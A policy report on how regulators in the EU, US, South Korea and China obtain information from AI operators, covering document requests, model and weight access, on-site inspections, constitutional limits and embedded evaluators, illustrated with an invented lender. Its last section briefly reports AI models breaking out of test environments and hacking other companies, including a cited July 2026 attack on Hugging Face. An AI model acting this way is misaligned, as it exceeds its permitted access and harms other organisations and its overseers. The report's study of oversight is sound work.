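| Meta | Ways for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions | Binding commitments |
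| TikTok | Compliance with the Digital Services Act | Preliminary finding of a breach, November 2026 |

The European Commission's findings on Meta (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*) and TikTok (listed among its November news; European Commission, 2026) are not final decisions, and both companies can still contest them. In the other Meta case, the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* records an agreed change without a fine. The change should make it easier for users to complain, which may give the Commission more evidence about illegal content.

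*What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, presents the 2026 cases as a test of the platforms' risk assessments, with a focus on children's safety and addictive design. These are harder to check than the safety of a toy, which an official can buy and send to a laboratory. Finding out whether a video feed makes teenagers less happy takes data from the platform and a comparison with teenagers who don't use it.

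### US federal agencies

Under budget office memorandum M-25-21, an agency with a high-impact system must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it and train the staff who operate it. It must also provide human oversight, give people a way to appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices and must stop using any system that doesn't comply.

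An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must explain the waiver in writing, track it and report it to the budget office.

The deadline has passed, but that does not show that agencies complied, and a count of waivers would not be enough to judge them either. Suppose two agencies each have 200 AI systems. One classifies 10 as high-impact and grants one waiver, while the other classifies 50 and grants five. Both have waived a requirement for 10% of their high-impact systems, but if their systems are similar, the first agency has left 40 more of them outside the rules. As in New York, those the rules are meant to cover largely decide whether the rules apply to them. To judge an agency, an outsider would need to see which systems it decided were not high-impact,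 and why.

The memorandum does not provide for fines. An agency that breaks the rules is supposed to switch the system off, which could be a strong sanction if the budget office insisted on it. This requirement also gives an agency that depends on a system a reason to grant waivers generously.

### What makes a report usable?

These duties differ in four ways that affect how much a regulator can learn from the results:

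| Duty | What triggers a report | Format | Denominator | If nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle crashes | A listed result, such as a death or an airbag going off | Standard form | No mileage, except from Cruise | Penalties, but no monthly confirmation of zero crashes |
| AI medical devices | Suspected harm or a dangerous malfunction | Standard form, often incomplete | No count of how often people use the device | Little oversight |
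| New York hiring tools | The employer's view of how much it relies on the tool | None | Applicant numbers, often with gaps | Fines possible, enforcement rare |
| Large online platforms | A yearly deadline | Mostly the platform's choice | Mostly the platform's choice | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| US federal agencies | The agency's own classification | Mostly the agency's choice | High-impact systems, as the agency counts them | The agency must stop using the system |

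What triggers a rule seems to matter most. Whether an airbag went off is a clear yes-or-no question, so a carmaker has little room to argue that a crash falls outside the rule. An employer in New York has more room, because it can argue about whether its recruiters gave more weight to a score or an interview. A standard form helps a regulator compare reports, but the missing locations in the FDA's data show that a form isn't enough if nobody rejects incomplete reports.

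Companies can often provide a denominator easily. A robotaxi company already knows how far its cars drive, and a lender knows how many people apply for loans. Companies can also easily confirm that nothing happened, and requiring them to do so makes a missing report a breach that a regulator can spot without investigating.

None of this would have exposed Cruise's omission, since its reports arrived on time and in the right form. NHTSA discovered the dragging from a video. Test purchases helped expose Temu's illegal products, and test calls exposed New York's broken complaint system. In each case, someone checked the official account against independent evidence.

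A credit regulator could do the same fairly cheaply. Suppose the invented lender, which refuses 8,600 people a month, reports that it upheld five complaints about wrongful refusals. The regulator picks 200 refusals at random, has its own staff reassess them, and finds that six were wrong. That is 3% of the sample, which suggests about 258 wrongful refusals in the month. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 95 to 550, but even the low end is 19 times the five complaints the lender upheld.

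## What information and model access can a regulator demand?

A credit regulator that wants to recheck 200 loan refusals needs the lender's files, and perhaps the model that scored the applicants. Regulators usually ask informally first. If that fails, EU law lets them compel answers to their questions and, in some cases, demand the source code or the trained model.

### From a conversation to the model's weights

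The AI Office gained its formal powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it still prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its powers if these talks do not settle its concerns. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that companies that signed the EU code of practice can expect more trust from the Commission, and that other providers can expect more requests for information.

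As a first formal step, the European Commission may request the documentation that the Act requires providers to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance, according to its *Article 91* page. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false answer. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for their answers.

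The AI Office may evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough or when it is investigating systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* page mentions access to source code and to an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send a model questions and collect the answers.

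The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further. Access may include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which largely determine its behaviour), the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Employee access could matter a lot because staff may be able to use versions without the public version's safety filters.

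The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission probably could not demand a model's weights to check whether the provider has a copyright policy. But the provider may not impose limits that materially impede the tests, and the Commission can specify a minimum query rate. The rate can matter a great deal, since a test with a million questions takes almost twelve days at one question a second and less than three hours at a hundred a second.

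The Commission can also require the provider to stop logging the tests, as far as necessary to protect them. Otherwise the provider could read the questions and train the model to answer them well.

Outside experts may run the evaluation. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and look at contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider earlier appointments by the Commission. The expert must declare any interests and maintain adequate security. A provider may object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the provider "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

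These are mostly factors to weigh, and a past contract does not automatically disqualify anyone. Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to test the most advanced models as thin, so a strict ban might leave the Commission with hardly anyone to appoint. Outside lawyers who see confidential files must report certain new jobs for three years after the investigation, but the regulation has no such rule for experts who test a company's model and then go to work there.

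### Requests about AI systems

The AI Office can seek information about the AI systems it supervises through either a voluntary simple request or a binding decision. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the request must warn of fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The decision must also warn of fines for incomplete answers and tell the company that it can go to the EU's Court of Justice.

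A simple request is quicker and less hostile, and a company with nothing to hide will probably answer it. But a company can answer the easy questions and skip the awkward one, so the AI Office would be wise to require the information by decision whenever a gap in the reply would matter.

National authorities, including the financial supervisors that oversee most banks' AI, get their basic powers from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). They can demand documents, technical specifications and supply-chain details. They can also obtain a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it. To obtain AI sold online, an authority might only need to open an ordinary customer account. A bank's internal scoring model is not for sale, so the bank's supervisor would have to ask for access.

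For high-risk systems, authorities also get full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests and checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Because the high-risk rules have been delayed, these extra powers will not help a credit regulator until December 2027.

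The main differences are easiest to see side by side:

| What the regulator wants | National authority, high-risk system | AI Office, AI system it supervises | AI Office, general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Yes | Yes, if the system is high-risk | If necessary to assess compliance |
| Source code | As a last resort | As a last resort, if the system is high-risk | If appropriate to the evaluation |
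| Weights | Not named | Not named, but it can order "access to" the system | If appropriate to the evaluation |
| No logging of its tests | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| Order to preserve records | Not named | Yes | Not named |

The rules for high-risk systems name source code but not weights. This is odd because the code of a modern AI system may be a fairly short program that loads and runs the weights, which contain most of what the model learned. A supervisor could argue that weights count as technical information about the product, but a bank could dispute that.

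The power to order a company to preserve records may be one of the most useful. The AI Office can impose a fine up to five years after a breach, and by then a lender may have deleted its logs and overwritten the model that made the disputed decisions. A preservation order prevents both if it arrives in time. The 2019 regulation's minimum list of powers does not include this one, so a bank's national supervisor would have to find it in national or financial law.

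Some of the information may belong to another company. If a bank's system uses a general-purpose model and the supervisor cannot get the details it needs from the model's provider, the supervisor can ask the AI Office under *Article 75*. The AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. Bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documentation. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments, their requests go through the market surveillance authority, though they keep any power under other laws to ask the company directly.

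### What does it cost to refuse, or to lie?

The maximum fines depend on whether the company provides a general-purpose model or operates an AI system under the AI Office's supervision:

| Conduct | Model provider | Operator of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Declines a simple request | No such category | No fine |
| Ignores a binding request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% |
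| Gives false or misleading information | €15 million or 3% | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Denies access | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% |

The higher of the two figures applies, except that smaller companies operating AI systems get the lower one. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists a 3% cap for model providers that ignore requests or deny access. Christoph mistakenly gives this cap as 1%.

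For AI systems, the fines give companies an incentive to answer a binding request falsely rather than refuse it. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for refusing, but only up to €100 million for a false answer. The AI Office has two ways to close this gap. It could argue that a false answer also fails to comply with the decision, so the higher cap applies. It could also charge the company up to about €1.4 million a day under *Article 75c* until it complies. It would have been simpler to set the cap for false answers at least as high as the cap for refusals.

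### South Korea and China

Article 40 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which also covers visits to premises, lets the science minister order an operator to submit data as part of a fact-finding investigation. Asia Business Daily reports that the ministry added this power during a subcommittee meeting, and the press criticised the haste. Companies worried that a single investigation could cripple a start-up, according to Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*. The government promised exceptions in the decree, and companies then asked for clear criteria for these exceptions.

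As written, the power looks weak, because refusing to submit data is not among the few breaches the Act punishes with fines. There is also little experience of how the power works in practice, because the ministry is generally investigating only in exceptional cases during 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration.

China collects more of its information before a service reaches the public. If a generative AI service could sway public opinion, the 2023 Interim Measures require its provider to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its use and the provider's own assessment of it. Under Article 19, the provider must also explain to inspectors where its training data came from, how much there is, what kinds it includes, how people labelled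 it and how the algorithm works. Officials must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese officials test the models in practice. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were putting large numbers of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba and several start-ups, many of them about politically sensitive subjects, and reviewing training data. A Chinese technical standard from the same year called for companies to test their models on at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90%.

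A pass mark like this can show whether a model usually avoids forbidden answers. It is much less useful for detecting a lender's model that treats two groups differently, because each answer might look acceptable on its own. One advantage of China's system over the EU's is that the regulator has a file on every covered service before anything goes wrong. But the public sees little of the files, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filings have made the services safer.

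### What can an evaluator learn at each level?

Suppose the invented lender now uses a language model to read each application and recommend approval or refusal. A regulator wants to know whether the model treats groups A and B differently.

With access only to an interface, the regulator could write 1,000 applications and submit each one twice, changing nothing but the name. One version has a name common in group A and the other a name common in group B. The results might be:

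| Model's recommendation | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Approve both | 560 |
| Refuse both | 360 |
| Approve only the group A version | 60 |
| Approve only the group B version | 20 |

The model approves 62% of the group A versions and 58% of the group B versions, a gap of 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.3 to 5.7 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap. Pairing the applications makes the interval much narrower. If the regulator had sent 1,000 unrelated applications for each group and got the same rates, the interval would have run from −0.3 to 8.3 points, and the regulator could not have ruled out a gap of zero.

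This is good evidence that the name affects the model's recommendation. But the invented applications may not resemble real ones, and the model behind the interface may not be the version the lender used in March. The lender might also remove names before applications reach the model, in which case the fault would not affect any applicants.

A regulator can use logs to check whether the gap of 4 percentage points carries over to actual applicants. If it carried over to the 5,000 people in group B who apply each month, the model would recommend refusing about 200 more of them because of their names. The logs would show whether the model received the names, what it recommended and whether loan officers overruled it. If officers reversed 150 of those 200 recommendations, the other 50 people would still be refused loans.

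A regulator with only the logs cannot separate the effect of a name from the effect of, say, higher debts. The best test is for the regulator to take real applications from the logs, change only the name and run them through the saved March version of the model.

Training data and source code help explain a gap. The data might contain years of decisions by loan officers who were harsher on group B, and the code might contain a rule that sends certain postcodes to a stricter check. The regulator still has to test the trained model, because neither the data nor the code proves how it behaves.

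An evaluator who has the weights can run a private copy of the model and measure its internal activity as it processes an application. One method is to train a small program, called a probe, to predict the applicant's group from this activity. If the probe predicts well, the model holds information about the group but may not use it. The evaluator can then suppress the pattern the probe found and rerun the 1,000 pairs. If the gap falls from 4 points to 1, the model was probably relying on that pattern. If the gap stays at 4, the model may not use that pattern, or it may hold the same information elsewhere.

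The weights also let an evaluator calculate which parts of an application influence the result most. The name test can only detect the effect of names, but this calculation could expose a stand-in for group B that the regulator had not thought of, such as the name of a school. The weights don't show what the lender did with the recommendations, however. For an ordinary discrimination case, a regulator would often learn more from good logs and a saved model it can query than from the weights alone.

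### Secrets, stolen weights and private data

Companies reasonably worry about handing over this material, because a competitor could learn a lot from training data, source code or test results. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how the Act gives more sensitive information to fewer people, who must keep it confidential, while the public gets only a summary of the training content.

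Under *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and must delete it once they no longer need it. These protections make a trade secret a poor reason to refuse the regulator altogether, but Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that secrecy claims make enforcement harder. In cases about general-purpose models, the Commission can require a company to justify each secrecy claim document by document, and may treat the information as non-confidential if the company does not.

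Stolen weights would do more lasting damage. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could run the model without paying to train it, and could remove its safeguards. Article 78 requires "adequate and effective" security but does not set a specific standard, and the implementing regulation does not require evaluators to leave the weights on the provider's machines.

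The power to disable logging makes this worse, because the logs that would show a provider which questions the Commission asked might also reveal a theft. The regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own log instead. An independent body could hold an encrypted record and open it only after a suspected leak, which would protect both the test and the model.

Logs also raise a privacy problem, because they hold the finances of loan applicants or the private conversations of chatbot users. A regulator rechecking 200 refusals doesn't need all 8,600 from that month, and it could usually have the names replaced with codes. Article 75a limits the AI Office to using what it collects for the purposes of the AI Act. National authorities have looser limits. They must report anything of potential interest to competition authorities every year, and those that supervise banks should pass relevant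 findings to the European Central Bank. This coordination is sensible, but it may make a bank more guarded in its answers.

The AI Act does not specifically protect companies from self-incrimination, so they must rely on general EU law. In *Orkem*, a competition case from 1989, the Court of Justice held that a company must hand over existing documents and answer factual questions, but the Commission cannot force it to admit a breach. A lender would therefore have to disclose how many refusals it found to be wrong in March, but could decline to answer "why did you discriminate against these applicants?"

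The law requires a lender to write down its risks in a risk management plan, which the regulator can then demand. A plan that records a known bias and no remedy comes close to an admission of fault, so a cautious lawyer may advise the lender to write less. Regulators could reduce that temptation by lowering fines for companies that honestly recorded a problem and were really trying to fix it.

### Time to reply, the file and the courts

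Before fining a model provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The March 2026 draft allowed only 14, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes that contain only evidence. Three weeks is still short if a company has to repeat an evaluation that took months, but it can ask for an extension.

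The 2019 regulation gives operators of AI systems a weaker guarantee. They get at least 10 working days to be heard, but in an urgent case an authority can act first and hear them afterwards. There is no obvious reason why a small company that sells recruitment software should get less time than the developer of a frontier model.

A model provider can also see the evidence against it. It receives every document that the preliminary findings mention, with other companies' secrets redacted. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see nearly all of the rest unredacted, and they may not tell their client what it contains. This protects competitors that supplied evidence, but it also keeps the material from the engineers who built the model, who may be the most likely to notice a flawed test. The outside experts have one week to ask for a version that they can show to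 the company.

Court review is stronger for fines than for access. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the AI Office's fines on operators of AI systems. A provider can also challenge an order to hand over its weights, but under the EU treaties it must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the order. A provider that wins its case can recover a fine, but winning helps little if the weights have already leaked.

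The Commission can make the demand without a judge's prior approval, although officials may need a judge's permission to enter the same company's offices. Requiring approval for every document request would make supervision very slow. But a quick check by a judge would be worth the small delay when the Commission wants a copy of the weights, and it could avoid needing that check by running its tests on the provider's own computers.

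## When may inspectors enter an operator's premises, and what may they do there?

A regulator can learn a lot about an AI system from documents and model tests, but much less about how staff use it or whether the operator is withholding records. Officials may have to visit to find out. South Korean and EU law both allow such visits, but an operator that refuses entry faces much milder consequences in South Korea.

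### South Korea's fact-finding investigations

Shin & Kim explain that Article 40 of the AI Basic Act lets the science minister open a fact-finding investigation after discovering or suspecting a breach, or after receiving a report or complaint about one. The breach must concern the duties to disclose and label AI, the safety duties for models above the compute threshold, or the duties for high-impact AI. A refused loan applicant, or a loan officer who thinks the bank's human review is a sham, could therefore trigger an investigation by reporting the bank. But if a court accepted the argument that a bank's in-house AI falls outside the Act, the minister could not use Article 40 to inspect that system.

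Officials can enter the operator's premises and examine business records, operational documents and other materials, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. They must follow Korea's general law on administrative investigations, which usually requires written notice seven days before a visit. They can skip the notice if it might lead the operator to destroy evidence. A week is enough time to delete records, so the effectiveness of inspections depends heavily on how readily the ministry uses that exception.

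The ministry added Article 40 to the bill on 21 November 2024, the same day a parliamentary subcommittee approved it. Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed* reports that the ministry told lawmakers it needed the power for problems such as deepfake crimes, and that they passed the clause with little discussion. The subcommittee also approved other contentious bills in the same five-hour meeting. One lawmaker's aide complained that the state could now investigate companies whenever it wanted. Although complaints are easy to make, that overstates the power, because the minister needs at least a suspicion or a complaint to investigate.

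Start-ups worried about malicious complaints. One representative told the ministry that such a complaint would force a small company with no legal team to divert staff and time to the investigation, Asia Economy reports. Asia Economy's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* says the ministry's draft decree of September 2025 would let it skip an investigation if it already had enough evidence, or if it judged that someone had complained for personal gain or to obstruct officials.

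The exception for personal gain could exclude valid complaints. A rejected applicant or a company reporting a competitor hopes to gain from complaining, but either may be right. The ministry said it would take its criteria from existing laws on investigations and petitions. It would do better to consider whether a complaint comes with evidence than why someone made it.

The draft still allowed investigations during the Act's first year and postponed only the fines. According to Asia Economy, the minister told parliament in October 2025 that the government was considering a grace period for investigations too. The ministry later granted one.

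Even after the grace period, the sanctions will be weak. Article 43 caps fines at 30 million won and does not punish refusing entry. An operator that turned inspectors away would risk a fine only if the minister then ordered it to correct a breach and it disobeyed. But the minister needs evidence to justify such an order, and that evidence may be inside the building. A bank would probably still let the inspectors in, because a refusal would look bad to its financial regulator.

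### What EU officials may do on site

The EU's July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a more detailed power. Under Article 75a(4), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, its officials may:

- enter an operator's business premises, land or property in the EU
- examine books, data and other relevant material on any medium
- take copies
- ask staff for explanations and record the answers
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires

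The power builds on the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which allows unannounced visits. The AI Office must inform the national authority beforehand and must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, the fines it risks and its right to go to the Court of Justice.

Officials use a seal to stop staff from removing papers or wiping a computer overnight. A seal offers little protection for a model in the cloud, which an employee in another city could still delete. At the start of the visit, the AI Office should therefore order the company to preserve its data.

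If the company obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help, and can call the police where appropriate. Some countries also require a judge's authorisation. The judge can ask why the AI Office suspects a breach, how serious the breach would be and how the company was involved, and can refuse if the coercive measures are arbitrary or excessive. But the judge may not ask whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision. This split between the national judge and the Court of Justice comes almost word for word from EU competition law.

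The AI Office may also apply to a judge as a precaution, before anyone has refused entry. This is sensible because a company could otherwise delete files during the several hours officials need to find a judge. Officials must warn the company of fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, and the AI Office can recover the full cost of its enforcement work from an operator that broke the rules.

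The detailed procedure was still a draft in November 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft's rules on limitation periods and access to the file, but recommends stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. That protection matters for inspections because officials often need an insider to tell them where to look.

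### Who inspects which system?

The AI Office can use Article 75a only for the systems it supervises:

| AI system | Who would normally inspect |
|---|---|
| A chatbot whose provider also built the underlying model | AI Office |
| An AI system built into a very large online platform | AI Office |
| Recruitment software that one company builds on another's model | National market surveillance authority |
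| A bank's credit-scoring system | National financial supervisor |

National authorities have their own power of entry under the 2019 regulation. Each country decides whether its officials can use it directly or must go through another authority or a court. National authorities can also inspect on the AI Office's behalf, but they then follow their own national law, so what inspectors may do could depend on which country the AI Office chooses.

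The high-risk rules are delayed until December 2027, so a visit before then would have to concern another part of the Act, such as its bans on certain uses of AI. A supervisor that wanted to see a bank's loan-screening system before that date would have to rely on banking law.

### Two limits of the EU power

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act cover general-purpose models. They let the Commission request information, evaluate a model and require its provider to take measures, but they do not let it enter premises. An evaluation may involve using the computers that host the model, but not searching the provider's offices. If the AI Office suspected that a developer had hidden a dangerous test result, it could demand the result, fine the developer for a false answer and run the test again itself, but it could not arrive unannounced to copy the research team's messages and question the engineer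 who ran the test.

The AI Office might get around this if the developer also sells a chatbot built on the model. It supervises the chatbot as an AI system, so it could enter the developer's premises to investigate a suspected breach involving the chatbot. Article 75a lets it use what it collects for any purpose of the AI Act, which would seem to include a case about the model. But the Court of Justice has ruled against a similar workaround.

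In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Commission inspected the German railway company over its electricity prices. Before the visit, it had also told its officials about a separate complaint against one of the company's subsidiaries, though the inspection decision did not mention that complaint. The officials found documents about the subsidiary, and the Commission issued two more inspection decisions, both of which the Court annulled. Officials may follow up on something they come across by chance, but they may not use an inspection into one suspected infringement as cover to search for evidence of another. The AI Office would therefore need a real suspicion about the chatbot, and would have to limit its search to that suspicion.

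Article 75a also covers only premises in the EU, but many leading developers keep most of their researchers and computers in the United States or China. Their European offices may contain mainly lawyers and sales staff. Officials inspecting an office in Dublin could examine data on any medium, but the article does not specify whether that includes files on a California server that staff can open from the office.

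A case from another field suggests that an AI developer could not count on keeping files from inspectors just by storing them abroad. In 2024 the Commission inspected the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, over suspected foreign subsidies. It asked for employees' mailboxes that were on servers in China. The Dutch and Polish companies asked the EU's General Court to suspend the inspection decision, but the court's president refused. That ruling was only interim and was made under a different law.

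Questioning people is harder. If the engineers who trained a model all work in San Francisco, the AI Office can send them written questions through their employer, but it cannot visit their office unless the developer agrees. The developer might agree to avoid more intrusive demands.

South Korea has a similar problem. Its Act applies to foreign companies whose AI affects the Korean market, and the draft decree required the larger ones to appoint a local representative. That representative can be a law firm, and inspectors who visited its office would find very little to inspect.

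### Constitutional limits in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety inspector visited an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho that the safety agency had selected without receiving a complaint. The owner demanded a warrant, and the Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed one, even though the safety law allowed warrantless inspections.

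The Court made such warrants fairly easy to get. The agency has to show that it chose the firm under a reasonable general plan based on neutral criteria, but not that the firm probably broke the law. It can also apply without telling the firm, so the visit remains a surprise. An AI regulator could probably meet this standard by selecting lenders at random from a list, even if it suspected none of them.

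The Court allows warrantless inspections in a few "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police searched a Brooklyn junkyard under a law on vehicle dismantling and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search and set out three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary for the rules to work, and the law must substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice of what to expect and limiting inspectors' discretion.

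In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels because it found that running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public. AI developers face far fewer rules than businesses in any of the four industries, which weakens the case for adding AI to the list. But a court might find it harder to dismiss the risk from a model that can break into other companies' computers.

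*Patel* also concerned records. Los Angeles required hotels to show guest registers to police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck this down because owners couldn't ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they faced punishment. A law that punished a lender on the spot for withholding its decision logs would probably have the same flaw.

Banks are a partial exception because US bank examiners already have broad access to their books and often work on site. Examiners could review a loan-screening model during an ordinary examination much more easily than a new AI agency could arrange its first visit to a software company.

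### Constitutional limits in Europe

European courts also apply privacy rights to business premises, but they place more weight on review after an inspection. In *Delta Pekárny* (2014), the Czech competition authority had inspected a bakery company without a court order. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation, by four votes to three, because no judge had approved the inspection beforehand and no court had properly reviewed it afterwards. The Court said that a thorough later review of the facts and the law can make up for the lack of a prior warrant.

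In *Deutsche Bahn*, the Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to the Commission's own inspections. The railway company argued that the Commission should have obtained a judge's approval first. The Court disagreed, because the company could challenge the inspection decision afterwards and, if it won, the Commission could not use the evidence.

This works better for evidence than for secrets. A court can order the Commission to ignore an email it should not have copied, but it can't undo a leak of model weights. Article 75a lets officials take copies of data "in any form", with no exception for weights.

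### What could an inspector learn at a lender?

The invented lender's model wrongly refuses 600 people a month. Its risk management plan relies on loan officers to catch 40% of these errors, which leaves 360, within the lender's limit of 400. The plan states that five officers spend about 14 minutes on each of the 3,000 borderline cases a month. The arithmetic is right, since five people who each work seven hours a day for 20 days have 42,000 minutes between them, or 14 minutes a case.

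An inspector arrives unannounced and finds only two officers reviewing loans. The lender moved the other three to debt collection in the spring and never updated the plan. Together, the two officers have 16,800 minutes a month, or 5.6 minutes a case. The inspector questions them and learns that they need a manager's approval to overturn a refusal but can confirm one with one click. Neither fact is in the documents the lender submitted, which say that officers "may overrule the model at any time".

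These discoveries suggest that officers catch fewer than 40% of the errors, but don't prove it. The inspector therefore takes 200 old applications that independent assessors agree the model wrongly refused, and puts them through the lender's whole process as if they were new. The officers catch 50, or 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 31%. If the model still makes 600 errors a month, between 414 and 486 people remain wrongly refused, so the lender is over its limit even at the low end of that range. The real number could be higher, since people tend to work more carefully when an inspector is present.

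For the same reason, the inspector shouldn't rely on watching the officers work. If they spend ten minutes on each case during the visit but the logs show an average of five in the previous month, the logs better reflect normal practice.

The inspector also needs to know whether the lender uses the same model that the regulator tested earlier. On site, the inspector can trace an incoming application to the live server and calculate a hash of the model file there. A hash is a short fingerprint that will almost certainly change if even one digit of the file does. The lender could email a hash, but the regulator would have to trust that it came from the right file.

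As a decent remote substitute, the regulator could send test applications to the live system and compare the results with those from its own copy of the model. If the two models disagreed on 5% of such applications, 100 tests would reveal at least one disagreement more than 99% of the time. But the tests would have to look like ordinary applications, and the lender's identity checks might reject invented customers.

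| Question | Remote check | Visit |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing a name change the recommendation? | Works well with access to the model | Adds little |
| Do approval rates differ between groups? | Works well with complete logs | Adds little |
| Is the tested model the one in use? | Fairly good | Better |
| Do loan officers really make the decisions? | Review times and overrides give a partial answer | Much better |
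| Did the lender withhold records? | Rarely shows it | Sometimes shows it |

The fourth question matters especially in South Korea, where a loan system is generally not high-impact if officers with real authority make the decisions. A bank can easily write that they do, so the ministry may have to talk to the officers to find out whether the Act's main duties apply to the bank.

A visit can also miss a lot. The officers might not speak freely in front of their manager, and Article 75a does not say whether officials can insist on seeing them alone. Some officers may work from home, and the article's list of business premises, land and property does not clearly cover homes. EU competition law explicitly covers private homes, but requires a judge's authorisation first. If the lender has overwritten the model it used in March, searching the office will not recover it.

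It would usually make sense for the regulator to start remotely, by testing the model and sampling its logs, and to visit if the results don't match the lender's account or if someone at the lender reports a problem. The regulator should also visit a few lenders chosen at random, because a lender that falsifies its records well enough would pass the remote checks.

### Should evaluators stay inside AI companies?

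An inspector on a three-day visit can observe how a company works only during those days. Several proposals would instead station evaluators inside the largest AI developers for long periods, much as the US nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, would have government staff test models before a company deployed them, even for internal use only (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two other bills before Congress, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would have independent organisations do the testing. None of the three was law in early December 2026. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest problem.

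*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives the sponsors' case for the bill. Jacobs, a Democrat, argues that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, wants outsiders to check the companies' work before their most powerful systems are widely used.

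The main argument for stationing evaluators inside companies is that some dangers arise long before a release. Outside testers have often seen only the final model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model, and an outsider with access only to the model cannot check those. Apollo Research does this kind of work and would gain from more of it, but its point about timing is correct.

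GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds a security argument for giving evaluators access similar to an employee's. They can then work on the developer's own systems, under its security controls, so the developer doesn't have to send the weights elsewhere. The paper recommends continuous assessments that cover how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models pursue their intended goals. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months and have a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

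The most obvious objection to embedding evaluators in a company is that they may come to see things its way. They eat with its staff, depend on its cooperation and may hope to work there one day. To limit this risk, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. It also calls for each company to host several evaluator organisations and let them publish their disagreements. These conditions would help, but they don't address the risk that an evaluator will soften a report to get its contract renewed.

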